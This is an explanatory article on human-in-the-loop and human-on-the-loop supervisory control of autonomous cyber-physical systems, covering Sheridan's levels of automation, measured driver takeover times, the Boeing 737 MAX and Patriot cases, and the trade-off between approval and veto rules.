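# Human-on-the-loop supervisory control of autonomous cyber-physical systems

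## What it means to be in, on or out of the control loop

In human-on-the-loop supervisory control, a machine senses, decides and acts by itself, while a person watches from time to time, changes its goals and limits, and can stop it. Autopilots, chemical plants, missile batteries and drones all run this way for at least part of their work. In human-in-the-loop control, by contrast, the machine takes no action until a person supplies or approves it. Engineers, soldiers and lawyers do not always mean the same thing by these terms.

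Cyber-physical systems are physical processes that computers sense and control through feedback. Home heating with an electronic thermostat is a small example. A sensor measures the air temperature, a processor compares it with the temperature the household wants, and a switch turns the boiler on if the room is too cold and off once it is warm enough. This repeated cycle of measuring, comparing and acting to reduce the difference is a control loop. It is a loop because the boiler's heat changes the temperature the sensor measures next. An airliner or a refinery contains many such loops, some of which repeat many times a second.

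### Two loops, one inside the other

A household helps run its boiler even though nobody stands beside it. Somebody lowers the temperature before a holiday, or switches the boiler off after smelling gas. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the standard account of this arrangement, which he called supervisory control. In his strict definition, one or more people intermittently program a computer and receive information from it, and the computer closes the control loop by itself.

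In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan reproduce Sheridan's diagram of supervisory control, which is easiest to read as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the computer drives actuators (the parts that push, heat or steer), the actuators change the task, and sensors report the change to the computer. In the outer loop, the computer shows the person what is happening through displays, and the person responds through controls. The inner loop has to keep up with the physical process, while the outer loop runs whenever the person has a reason to look, and the person uses it to set a new target or limit or to command a stop.

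With an undersea robot arm that Sheridan's laboratory worked on in the late 1970s, the operator chose the task, and the computer carried it out and checked the result. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided the arm to the nut, recorded the position, and strung together a few commands: grip, make half a turn, pull. If the pull met more force than a threshold the operator had set, the nut was still on the thread, so the computer moved the arm back, let go and began again. If it met less, the nut was free, and a second string of commands put it in a box. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick, or freeze everything with a stop button.

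Splitting the work this way reduces the effect of communication delay. Someone steering a distant arm by video over a slow link is always reacting to an old picture and tends to overcorrect. If the inner loop runs on the seabed, the same delay only makes the person slower to assign jobs and check on them.

The split also frees the operator to do other work. Duke University's *Human-On-Loop Research* describes cyber-physical systems as commonly supervisory in this sense, with enough autonomy that operators can attend intermittently to the system and to other tasks. This freedom is most of the economic case for the design, but it also creates risk, because a person who has been attending to something else must first work out what has happened.

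### The three designs

What happens when the person does nothing usually shows whether they are in, on or out of the loop. An in-the-loop boiler would message the household whenever the room got cold and stay off until somebody tapped "yes". An ordinary thermostat is an on-the-loop design because it heats the room unless somebody intervenes. An out-of-the-loop version would run in a locked building with no display, remote link or reachable switch, so nobody could approve its actions, watch it or stop it while it ran.

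| | Human-in-the-loop | Human-on-the-loop |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts an action | The person, by doing it or by approving the machine's proposal | The machine, within goals and limits that the person has set |
| What happens if the person is silent | Nothing; the action waits or lapses | The action goes ahead |
| How often the person must attend | At every action that needs approval, or continuously if the person is steering | From time to time, and whenever something goes wrong |
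| How much human delay is tolerable | As much as the process can bear with no action taken | Any amount while the machine is right; once it is wrong, only the time left before intervention stops working |
| How it typically fails | The person becomes a bottleneck, or approves by habit | The person notices too late, or no longer understands the situation well enough to take over |

People who study automation call the first rule of silence management by consent and the second management by exception.

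The row on delay explains why designers move from the left column to the right. With a person in the loop, the system does nothing while the person hesitates. That is harmless in a cold room but could be fatal on a ship with a missile coming in. Putting the person on the loop removes the wait from routine actions, but the person's slowness still delays the response when the machine has gone wrong, which is when it matters most.

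The row on failure simplifies a longer list from Cummings and colleagues, who connect too much automation with fading skills, lost awareness of the situation, machines that cope badly with unexpected events, and slow diagnosis and takeover. With too little automation, they expect overload under time pressure, biased judgement and inconsistent results. A designer who moves a function from one column to the other replaces one set of problems with the other.

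"Out of the loop" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, the out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have been watching automation take over more slowly and less well than people who were doing the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), published in *Ergonomics*, tested several divisions of labour between operator and computer in a dynamic control task. Earlier designers had assigned each task to either the person or the machine, and researchers thought intermediate levels of automation might keep operators involved. A supervisor who is on the loop by design can suffer badly from the out-of-the-loop problem, but it can't arise in a human-out-of-the-loop design because nobody is there to take over.

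### Where the terms came from

The graded scale came well before the slogans. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control remote underwater vehicles, laid out ten levels of automation. In the form that later authors usually print, and put here in plainer words, they run as follows:

1. The person decides and does everything, with no help from the computer.
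2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then carries it out.
7. The computer acts, and then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if its own program so determines.
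10. The computer decides and acts alone and ignores the person.

The border between in and on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6, where the only change is that the person's silence lets the machine act instead of stopping it. Levels 7 to 9 are harder to place because they are defined by what the person is told, not by whether the person can still halt or reverse what the machine has begun. A person supervising a level 7 system is on the loop with a working stop control and plenty of time to use it, but out of the loop without them, whatever the system reports. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected. Critics also object to placing the levels on a single scale, because this assumes that more automation must mean less human control.

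Three decades later, the US Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) predicted that people would increasingly "no longer be 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'", monitoring how machines executed certain decisions. Unlike Sheridan's loop, this was the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), military strategist John Boyd's description of combat decision-making. The plan expected computers to shorten it to microseconds or nanoseconds by 2047. People would still be able to override the system or change its level of autonomy instantly. Commanders would set that level by type of mission, and sometimes by phase of a mission, much as they set rules of engagement for their troops. Machines could receive lethal authority only after political and military leaders had settled the legal and ethical questions.

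No one can override a decision that takes a microsecond, but a person can override the next decision, the rest of the mission or, if there is time, what follows from the first decision. How much protection this gives depends on how much harm the first decision could do.

*Losing Humanity* (2012) brought the three-way split to a wider public. Human Rights Watch wrote the report with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It sorted robotic weapons by how much human involvement they need to select targets and deliver force. In-the-loop weapons do so only on a human command, on-the-loop weapons operate under the oversight of a person who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons operate without any human input.

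Human Rights Watch's term "fully autonomous weapon" also covers weapons with a person on the loop whose supervision is so limited that they are effectively out of it. Later summaries tend to omit this qualification. A weapon with an override button can therefore still count as fully autonomous if the person behind the button can't actually supervise it. That ability is harder to establish than the presence of a button, and legal definitions of such weapons differ on it.

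### One system, several answers

Applying any of these labels to a whole machine is often a mistake. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system's work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Each stage can have a high or low level of automation, independently of the others.

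Whether a car is human-in-the-loop depends on which function is meant. In a modern car, radar and cameras acquire information about the road, and software analyses it to estimate which gaps are closing. In an emergency the car also selects the decision to brake and carries it out, but the driver can override it and is therefore on the loop for that function. Within the same minute, the car may use the same sensors and analysis to find a space in the next lane and propose a lane change. If it then waits for the driver to confirm the change, the driver is in the loop for that function.

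The level of automation also matters within a single stage. Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for matching missiles to missions. One gave operators detailed data with simple filtering, at about level 2 on the ten-level scale. The other used a graphical display and a search algorithm that narrowed the choices, at about level 3. In preliminary results, military users generally found that the detailed display made too much work for them, while the graphical one left out too much for them to understand the problem fully. A person made the decision in both versions, so both count as in the loop, but the quality of that decision depended on automation one stage earlier.

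Parasuraman and his co-authors presented their model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. David Kaber questioned how useful the model is in design, and Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplified and elaborated versions of it could address some of Kaber's concerns. That limited claim seems about right. The stages usefully show a designer where the choices lie, but choosing well still takes evidence about the particular task and the people who do it.

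### What people mean by "in the loop"

The phrase "in the loop" has at least three meanings. The oldest is continuous manual control. A driver holding a car in its lane is literally part of the feedback loop, with the eyes as the sensor and the hands working the actuator, and if the driver lets go, nothing corrects the car's path. Aviation engineers use "pilot in the loop" in this sense, and the out-of-the-loop problem is named after it. A person in this position can delay a response by perhaps a fraction of a second and can't do much else at the same time.

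Human Rights Watch's definition is instead based on a command or an approval. The person may have nothing to do for hours before saying yes or no. This work has little in common with steering, but both belong in the left column of the table because in both cases the action does not happen without the person.

Much writing on AI policy uses "human in the loop" even more loosely, for any human involvement at all. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the general practice of embedding human oversight in a computational system, then tries to distinguish the arrangements this includes. It does so using oracle machines from computability theory, which are programs that can pause, put a question to an outside source, in this case the human, and continue with the answer. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different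 sets of possible outputs, and being able to press an emergency stop doesn't qualify.

They therefore distinguish three classes. If the program never makes a real query, the human's role is "trivial monitoring", and the human can prevent the result but not change it. If the program makes exactly one real query and outputs the human's answer, they call it an "endpoint action". If it makes several, with no limit fixed in advance, they call it an "involved interaction". In their example, a route planner could offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work through destinations, departure times and stops with the driver to arrive at a route.

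Under this formal model, accepting or rejecting a single proposal is trivial monitoring, and so is watching with a finger on the stop button, although most people would call the first in the loop and the second on it. Sheridan's supervisor, who sits outside the fast loop but can keep changing its goals, may count as heavily involved. A person's place relative to the loop is therefore a poor guide to their influence on the result. The model also has a gap. Its oracle answers instantly, so it leaves out silence, which is what separates approval from veto. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not behave like abstract oracles, and they list insufficient reaction time among the ways such arrangements fail. That failure can matter more than all the others when the machine keeps moving while the person thinks.

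### Is "on the loop" too vague to use?

In the Carnegie Council essay *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen argue that the phrase "on the loop" does harm. They trace "in the loop" to an engineering requirement for a person who could halt the system, and accuse policymakers of adopting "on the loop" to move people further away. The history only partly supports this. The Air Force planners did foresee people stepping back, but engineers had worked out supervision from outside the fast loop by the 1970s, because people were too slow or too far away to be inside it.

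Their better point is that in a system that uses machine learning, no single person can understand and oversee the whole loop, which includes the sensors, the actuators, old and often poor data, the model and the interactions among all of these. A regulator therefore learns almost nothing from being told that someone is "on" the loop. They also object that supervisors get bored, skills decay, networks lag, and machines act too fast for people to challenge them. Their example of a working human check is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that an apparent nuclear attack was a false alarm. They write that he had 30 minutes, while today's automated systems decide in milliseconds.

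A defender of the term can accept most of this and still keep it, provided that whoever uses it also states three things: which function the person supervises, what the machine does by default if the person does not intervene, and how long the person has to change that. The Carnegie Council essay ends with similar advice, to ask what the phrase means in the context of a specific system. No wording will keep a bored supervisor attentive, so the objections about attention and skill remain. They don't favour the alternative either, because clicking "approve" all day is also dull, and Cummings and colleagues list complacency and boredom among the problems of too little automation.

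The Patriot air-defence missile is accurately called an on-the-loop weapon in its automatic mode, but the label omits what happens by default and how long the operator has to intervene. The battery launches at a target unless the operator vetoes the launch within about 15 seconds. Cummings and colleagues judge that too short to identify the false targets the radar was known to produce, or to check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18.

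## Working out whether a person can intervene in time

An engineer can check whether an interval like the Patriot operator's 15 seconds is long enough by adding up everything that has to happen after the first sign of trouble, then comparing the total with the time the process allows:

time available > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + machine's response time

The time available starts at the first sign a person could act on and ends at the moment of harm. The machine's response time is how long the machine takes to respond after the person acts, such as the time a valve takes to close or brakes take to slow a car. The time available minus the machine's response time is the time budget, the period in which an intervention still works.

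The time a person has to intervene can be much shorter than the time left before an accident. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 mph) warns its driver of a stationary lorry 120 metres ahead. Without braking, the car will hit the lorry in four seconds. If it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 56 metres to stop, so the brakes must come on within the first 64 metres. The car covers that distance in 2.1 seconds, so the driver has 2.1 seconds to notice the warning, understand it, decide what to do and press the pedal.

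### From a reflex to a diagnosis

A person who is waiting for a light to come on, and only has to press a button when it does, takes about 0.2 seconds to respond. This simple reaction time is a lower limit for every task in which a person responds to a signal.

Choosing between responses takes longer. In 1952 the British psychologist William Hick measured how quickly people pressed the right key when one of several lamps lit up, and found that their times grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. A common form of Hick's law, for n equally likely choices, is

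T = a + b log₂ n

where a is the simple reaction time and b is the time added by each doubling of the choices. With a at 0.2 seconds and b at 0.15, which are typical values, two choices take 0.35 seconds and eight take 0.65. On these figures even a large panel of buttons would cost a trained operator less than a second.

Hick's law covers only the easy case, in which people know every possible signal and the right response to each, as his subjects did. A supervisor whose machine has just done something odd may not know which signals matter, and has to form an idea of what is wrong before identifying possible responses. No comparable formula exists for how long that diagnosis takes, which can be anything from a second to longer than the process allows.

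Driving research gives some idea of how long people take to understand a situation before they intervene. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which people driving manually responded to sudden events in about one second. With adaptive cruise control or assisted steering, drivers took 1.1 to 1.5 seconds longer to respond to a sudden failure. Drivers of highly automated cars took 2.96 seconds on average to respond to a request to take over. The physical response is much the same in each case, so much of the difference probably comes from shifting attention and working out what is happening on the road, although reaching for the controls also takes time.

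Denser traffic gives a driver more to take in before resuming control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) tabulates one experiment in which young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds to resume control in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

Surprise is harder to study, because participants in a takeover experiment expect to take over. The nearest measure is the difference between a participant's first and second takeover times. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, found that drivers were about a second faster the second time. Drivers who could anticipate the request were about half a second faster, though few studies had tested this. A design that relies on times from well-practised participants may therefore allow about a second too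 little for somebody meeting the failure for the first time.

Supervisory control may help least when a situation is most uncertain. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the engineer Mary Cummings described a limited experiment on flying an army drone. Supervisory control helped in normal conditions but could slow things down as uncertainty grew, for instance in a simulated accident, though even then it did no worse than manual control.

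### Why a person cannot steer a fast process

The analysis so far covers a single intervention, but a person who takes over manual control has to keep making corrections, and each one arrives late. If the process is fast, this delay can make manual control fail even when the person took over promptly.

The standard way to calculate the effect is the crossover model of Duane McRuer, an American aerospace engineer. He found that pilots adapt to whatever they are flying, so that the pilot and the aircraft together behave in a simple and predictable way. In the form given by Tohidi and Yildiz (2020), in *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, the combined behaviour near the crossover frequency is

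Y(s) = ω_c e^(−τs) / s

The 1/s means the pair corrects at a rate proportional to the error, like somebody turning a tap further the longer the bath stays cold. The term with τ (tau) is a pure delay, which includes the lag of nerves and muscles. The crossover frequency ω_c, in radians per second, measures how aggressively the pair corrects. The pair leaves changes much faster than ω_c largely uncorrected.

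A correction that arrives half a cycle late, or 180 degrees, pushes in the wrong direction and makes the error worse. The phase margin is the number of degrees by which the loop avoids this at the crossover frequency. The 1/s uses up 90 degrees. The delay uses up a further ω_c × τ radians, so

phase margin = 90° − 57.3° × ω_c × τ

With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the margin disappears quickly:

| Crossover frequency | Lost to the delay | Phase margin |
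|---|---|---|
| 1 rad/s | 17° | 73° |
| 3 rad/s | 52° | 38° |
| 5 rad/s | 86° | 4° |
| 5.2 rad/s | 90° | 0° |

Control engineers usually want a phase margin of at least about 30 degrees. At 4 degrees the loop is stable, but a small disturbance sets off an oscillation that takes a long time to die away, and slightly more delay would make the oscillation grow.

People work close to this limit. Tohidi and Yildiz fitted curves to older experimental data and got crossover frequencies of about 3 to 5 radians per second for slowly moving targets. The lower figure is for the hardest of the three processes, in which the control sets acceleration instead of position or speed. The effective delay varies with the task, so the table is illustrative, not a prediction for any one pilot.

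A pilot can recover some margin by correcting more gently. But correcting at 1 radian per second takes more than a second to remove most of an error, so the pilot will lose control of an unstable aircraft that diverges faster than that. People under pressure also tend to make stronger corrections. Tohidi and Yildiz note that tasks needing more attention lead people to make stronger inputs, which can produce pilot-induced oscillation, where pilot and aircraft keep driving each other back and forth.

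Earlier warning doesn't help with this problem, because a supervisor with a minute's notice still can't hand-fly an aircraft that needs ten corrections a second. For a process like that, the useful interventions are ones the machine can carry out itself, such as going to a new target, switching to a backup controller or shutting down. Communication delay also counts towards τ. A remote link that adds another 0.3 seconds halves the crossover frequency an operator can use for the same phase margin.

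### Measured takeover times

Most of the evidence on how long people need to take control comes from studies of driving, where researchers can put ordinary drivers in a simulator and ask them to take over. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which gave 520 average takeover times, one per experimental condition. They measured the time from the request, or the event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

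That range overstates the differences in what drivers can do. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and drivers used some of that time. Across the studies, takeover time averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in low-urgency ones. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and settle into their seats before taking over. Takeover time therefore reflects both how fast people can respond and how fast they think they need to, and the studies can't fully separate the two.

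Some other differences are large enough to affect a design. In studies that directly compared drivers who were holding a device such as a phone with drivers who were not, those holding one took 1.33 seconds longer to respond. Drivers also took about 1.4 seconds longer to answer a request they could only see than one they could hear or feel, though this estimate comes from very few studies. Age had no clear effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may make up for slower reactions with caution.

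In non-urgent takeovers, the time people need to resume control can vary widely between individuals. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, had 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitor the system in a simulated car on a motorway. When the system asked them to resume control, with nothing on the road forcing them to hurry, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Reading made them slower and more variable. The requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so even the slowest driver knew to expect another.

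In a follow-up on English motorways, Eriksson and colleagues put 12 drivers in a Tesla Model S, with a safety driver beside them. The median response time fell from 4.56 seconds in the simulator to 3.08 seconds on the road, but one response on the road took 15.41 seconds. Real danger can't be assumed to explain the whole gap, because drivers in the simulator had to press an on-screen button, while those in the Tesla could brake, steer or push a stalk and had extra driver training. In both settings, drivers were told to comply only when they felt it was safe, so a slow response was sometimes the right one.

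Professional test drivers look much faster. Google reported an average of 0.84 seconds over 272 automation failures, and Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in the vehicles of four manufacturers. These drivers are paid to watch for failures, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a customer who has been reading the news for half an hour will respond. A company that bases its time budget on its own test fleet will probably make it too short.

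*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines what happens after the driver has responded. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, all in cars whose drivers were supposed to be supervising the automation. Most of the analysis uses 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was holding a lane or following traffic, and excludes those where the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

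In 2,031 of these takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off, and the danger usually increased at first. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of the cases, its minimum was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch. An estimated quarter of the closing cases were still unresolved after five seconds.

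Time to collision rises only when the car slows, relative to the vehicle ahead, at a rate greater than the squared closing speed divided by the gap. A car closing at 10 metres per second with 25 metres left must brake at more than 4 metres per second squared, which is hard braking. Until the driver brakes that hard, time to collision keeps falling even though the driver is in control. A time budget that stops when the driver touches the brake therefore leaves out a dangerous part of the takeover.

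Wang and Zhou's data can't show how long drivers took to notice the problem, because most intervened without any request from the car. Many of the recordings came from volunteers using openpilot, a driver-assistance system that enthusiasts install in their own cars, and these drivers may watch the road more closely than most. The data also exclude drivers who never took over.

### The response time assumed for the Boeing 737 MAX

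The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of taking a person's response for granted in a certification case. Its Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software tilted the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and if that sensor failed, the pilots were supposed to recognise the unwanted movement and counter it.

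After investigating the Boeing 737 MAX's certification, the US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had relied on guidance that assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Yet in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down, and had judged the result catastrophic. Faulty sensors set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

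Four seconds may be enough for a pilot who feels the nose drop, knows why and pulls back. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced only the stabiliser's movement, not the sensor failure that would cause it. In the real aircraft, that failure also shook the control column to warn of a stall and triggered airspeed and altitude warnings. The crews had to work out which of these was the problem, and their responses did not match Boeing's assumptions. In terms of the time-budget test, Boeing had allowed time for noticing and acting but very little for understanding.

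Pulling back on the control column wasn't enough anyway. MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilots stopped trimming against it, so a crew could respond correctly and still face the same problem again. To stop MCAS from activating again, the crew had to diagnose the problem and then cut electrical power to the stabiliser trim. Designers should compare the time budget with the time a person needs to make the intervention that ends the danger, which may not be the first thing the person does.

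### Why the slow tail matters more than the average

Even when the average response time is within the time available, many people can still respond too late. Response times cluster at the fast end, because nobody can react in less than a fraction of a second, but some are much slower. Researchers often describe them with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a normal distribution.

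A hypothetical supervisor whose response times are lognormal, with a median of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.6 on the log scale, would miss a 6-second deadline about 12% of the time, even though the average response takes only 3.6 seconds. The deadline is twice the median, so its distance above the median on the log scale is the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693), or 1.16 standard deviations. About 12% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point.

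| Deadline | Responses that miss it |
|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 32% |
| 6 seconds | 12% |
| 8 seconds | 5% |
| 12 seconds | 1% |
| 19 seconds | 0.1% |

With a 6-second deadline, about one in eight necessary interventions will come too late. For a fleet that needs 1,000 interventions a year, that is about 120. Reducing the misses to one in a hundred requires twice as much time, and reducing them to one in a thousand requires about three times as much.

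Small errors in the time budget also matter more than they seem to. If the designer forgot that the machine needs one second to respond, the person has 5 seconds rather than 6, and misses rise from 12% to 20%. Making response times more consistent can help more than making them faster. With 6 seconds available, cutting the median from 3 seconds to 2.5 reduces misses to about 7%, while keeping the median at 3 and narrowing the spread from 0.6 to 0.4 reduces them to about 4%. Banning handheld devices may therefore help in two ways, since people using them respond more slowly and, as Zhang and colleagues found across the pooled studies, response times also vary more in slower conditions.

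Very slow responses may be more common than the lognormal distribution predicts. In the Tesla trial, the middle half of the takeover times spanned only 1.16 seconds around the 3.08-second median. A lognormal distribution with that spread would make a 15-second response practically impossible, yet one of only 12 drivers took that long. Very slow responses probably have different causes from ordinary ones, such as a missed request or a decision to wait for a gap in the traffic, so a curve fitted to ordinary responses won't predict them.

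The published averages also leave out people who never responded, because they have no response time to record. Zhang and colleagues note that accidents may come from extremes, such as a driver asleep at the wheel, and say their results can't be used to set a safe time budget. *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017) reports similar advice from the engineers who ran the newspaper experiment, who told designers to accommodate the full range of response times instead of the mean or median. No finite time budget accommodates a sleeping driver, so designers have to choose an acceptable rate of failures to respond in time and provide for those failures.

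### What to do when the test fails

The most obvious remedy is to warn drivers earlier. Zhang and colleagues recommend sensors that look further ahead and vehicles that pass warnings to each other. But a warning long before the danger is visible can look like a false alarm, and drivers may ignore it. Liang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 articles, conclude that outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, then get worse once it is unnecessarily long. They propose an adaptive budget equal to the predicted takeover time for this driver in this situation plus a buffer. The idea is sensible, but it depends on the prediction, which is least reliable for the rare slow responses that matter most. A related question in process plants is how much a safety case can rely on an operator's response.

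Slowing the process can gain more time than a better warning. If the car in the first example had been travelling at 20 metres per second instead of 30, it would have needed only 25 metres to stop, and the same 120-metre view would have given the driver 4.75 seconds instead of 2.1. Driving more slowly makes every journey longer, including those on which nothing goes wrong. An automated car can also gain time by starting to slow down as soon as it asks the driver to take over.

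If a system can enter a safe holding state when the person misses the deadline, the late response causes a delay instead of an accident. A car can stop on the hard shoulder, a drone can hover, and a chemical reactor can sit at low temperature with its feed closed. Some systems have no such state, and others can stay in it only for a while. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, and a hovering drone eventually runs out of battery.

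When a person would not have enough time to intervene, the machine has to act by itself within limits that people set beforehand. Automatic emergency braking works this way, as does the automatic ground-collision avoidance in some fighter aircraft. Airliner collision avoidance usually leaves the manoeuvre to the pilots, but it is designed for them to begin within about five seconds. When the machine acts by itself, people have to make their judgements at the design stage, when they have time to think but know less about the situation.

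The limits then have to hold even when the machine is wrong. MCAS could move the stabiliser by no more than 2.5 degrees in a single activation, but because it could activate repeatedly, nothing limited the total movement.

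## Choosing whether the machine waits for approval or acts unless stopped

Even when a person has time to intervene, the designer must decide what the machine does while that person is thinking. Suppose software in a water company's control room watches the pressure in the mains and can close a valve when it detects a probable burst. Closing the valve quickly keeps water out of people's cellars, but closing it on a healthy main cuts off several streets for nothing. The company has four options, from most human involvement to least:

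1. **The person initiates.** The software displays the pressures, and an operator who notices a drop closes the valve.
2. **The machine proposes and waits.** The software asks to close the valve and leaves it open until the operator says yes. This is an approval rule.
3. **The machine acts after a veto window.** The software announces that it will close the valve in 60 seconds, and does so unless the operator says no. This is a veto rule.
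4. **The machine acts and reports.** The software closes the valve at once and informs the operator, who can reopen it.

| | Operator is busy | Operator is wrong | Link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person initiates | Nobody notices the burst | A healthy main closes or a burst one stays open, and the software raises no objection | The valve stays open |
| Machine proposes and waits | Water escapes until the operator answers | The operator approves a false detection or refuses a correct one | The valve stays open |
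| Machine acts after a veto window | The valve closes, rightly or wrongly | The operator allows a false detection or stops a correct closure | The valve closes, and the operator can't stop it |
| Machine acts and reports | The valve closes, and any mistake lasts until the operator reads the report | The operator reopens a burst main or leaves a healthy one shut | The valve closes, and the operator neither knows nor can reopen it remotely |

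A failed link is especially troublesome under a veto rule, because the software receives the same silence whether the operator agrees, is away from the console or has lost the network connection. The console can send a signal every few seconds, with the software treating silence as consent only while those signals arrive. If they stop, the machine does whatever the designer chose in advance, which might be to close the valve anyway or, on an armed drone, to hold fire. The signals show that the console is working but can't confirm that anyone is watching it.

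The veto window should start when the warning appears on the operator's screen. If messages take 5 seconds each way, a 15-second window that starts when the machine sends the warning leaves the operator only 5 seconds to respond.

### Comparing the cost of delay with the cost of errors

An approval rule usually stops more of the machine's errors, but it also delays the correct actions. Let p be the share of the machine's intended actions that are wrong and C the cost of a wrong action that goes ahead. People catch a share a of the errors under approval and a share v under veto. Let d be the average extra cost per case of waiting for approval, compared with letting the veto window run out. Then the expected costs per case are

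approval: d + p(1 − a)C

veto: p(1 − v)C

and the veto rule is cheaper when

d > p(a − v)C

Suppose 1% of the software's burst detections are false, closing a healthy main costs £1,000, and operators catch 90% of false detections under approval but 50% under veto. Out of 1,000 detections, ten are false. Operators miss one under approval and five under veto, so the veto rule causes four more wrongful closures, which cost £4,000, or £4 per detection. If waiting for approval causes more than £4 of damage per detection on average, the company should use the veto rule.

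| Assumptions | Veto is cheaper if delay costs more than |
|---|---|
| As above | £4 |
| Only 0.1% of detections are false | £0.40 |
| A wrongful closure costs £100,000 | £400 |
| Operators catch 60% under approval, not 90% | £1 |
| Operators catch 50% under both rules | £0 |

The cost of delay has to include proposals that nobody answers. If 5% of proposals lapse because the operator is busy or the link is down, and each lapse causes £200 of damage, the average cost is about £10 per detection, even if operators answer all the others instantly. Operators also sometimes refuse a correct action, and a full comparison would add the cost of those refusals under both rules.

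The average outcome can be a poor basis for this choice when an error is irreversible. Saving a few pounds on each of a million cases doesn't obviously justify one avoidable death, even if it improves the average. A designer can set a limit on such harm that no saving may override, or require approval only for the irreversible part of an action. For instance, an armed drone could fly to a target unless an operator stops it, but wait for approval before firing.

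The formula also treats each error as a separate event. A faulty sensor might produce 50 false detections in one night, and closing 50 mains at once could do far more damage than closing them on 50 different nights. Limiting how many valves the software can close in an hour without approval would contain that risk.

People can err when the machine does, because both often rely on the same data. If two people each missed 10% of errors independently, together they would miss only 1%. But Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, cites research in which a second crew member caught relatively few errors because both pilots had a similar picture of the situation.

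Finally, the formula puts no value on having a person who made the decision and can answer for it.

### How many errors people catch

A company can use its records to estimate the machine's error rate and the cost of an error. The share of errors that people catch is harder to estimate, and the experiments give only a rough idea.

The most direct comparisons come from simulations in which one person supervises several drones. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had participants supervise up to four simulated aircraft under manual control, approval or veto. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that performance and situation awareness (the grasp of what is happening and what will happen next) were best under approval. The difference disappeared in a follow-up published in 2004.

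Cummings and Mitchell ran an experiment with 12 participants, each supervising four simulated drones in an attack on air defences. Three people used each of four versions of the control software. In three versions, participants armed and fired the weapons themselves, using a text table, a graphical timeline, or a timeline that also recommended schedule changes. In the fourth, the software armed and fired automatically, but a box appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand so that the participant could veto the action. Headquarters sometimes cancelled a target by text message, and a participant who missed the message could end up destroying the target.

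The participants destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the busier of their two sessions. Those with the veto destroyed more than those who had the same timeline but fired the weapons themselves, even though the veto group scored highest on questions about the current situation. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that the veto group trusted the automation without checking its actions against the updated orders. They doubted that a veto rule was suitable where a mistake could release a weapon. Their explanation is plausible, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with three people in a group, one inattentive participant could account for it. The group with the text table also destroyed more cancelled targets, although its weapons did not fire automatically.

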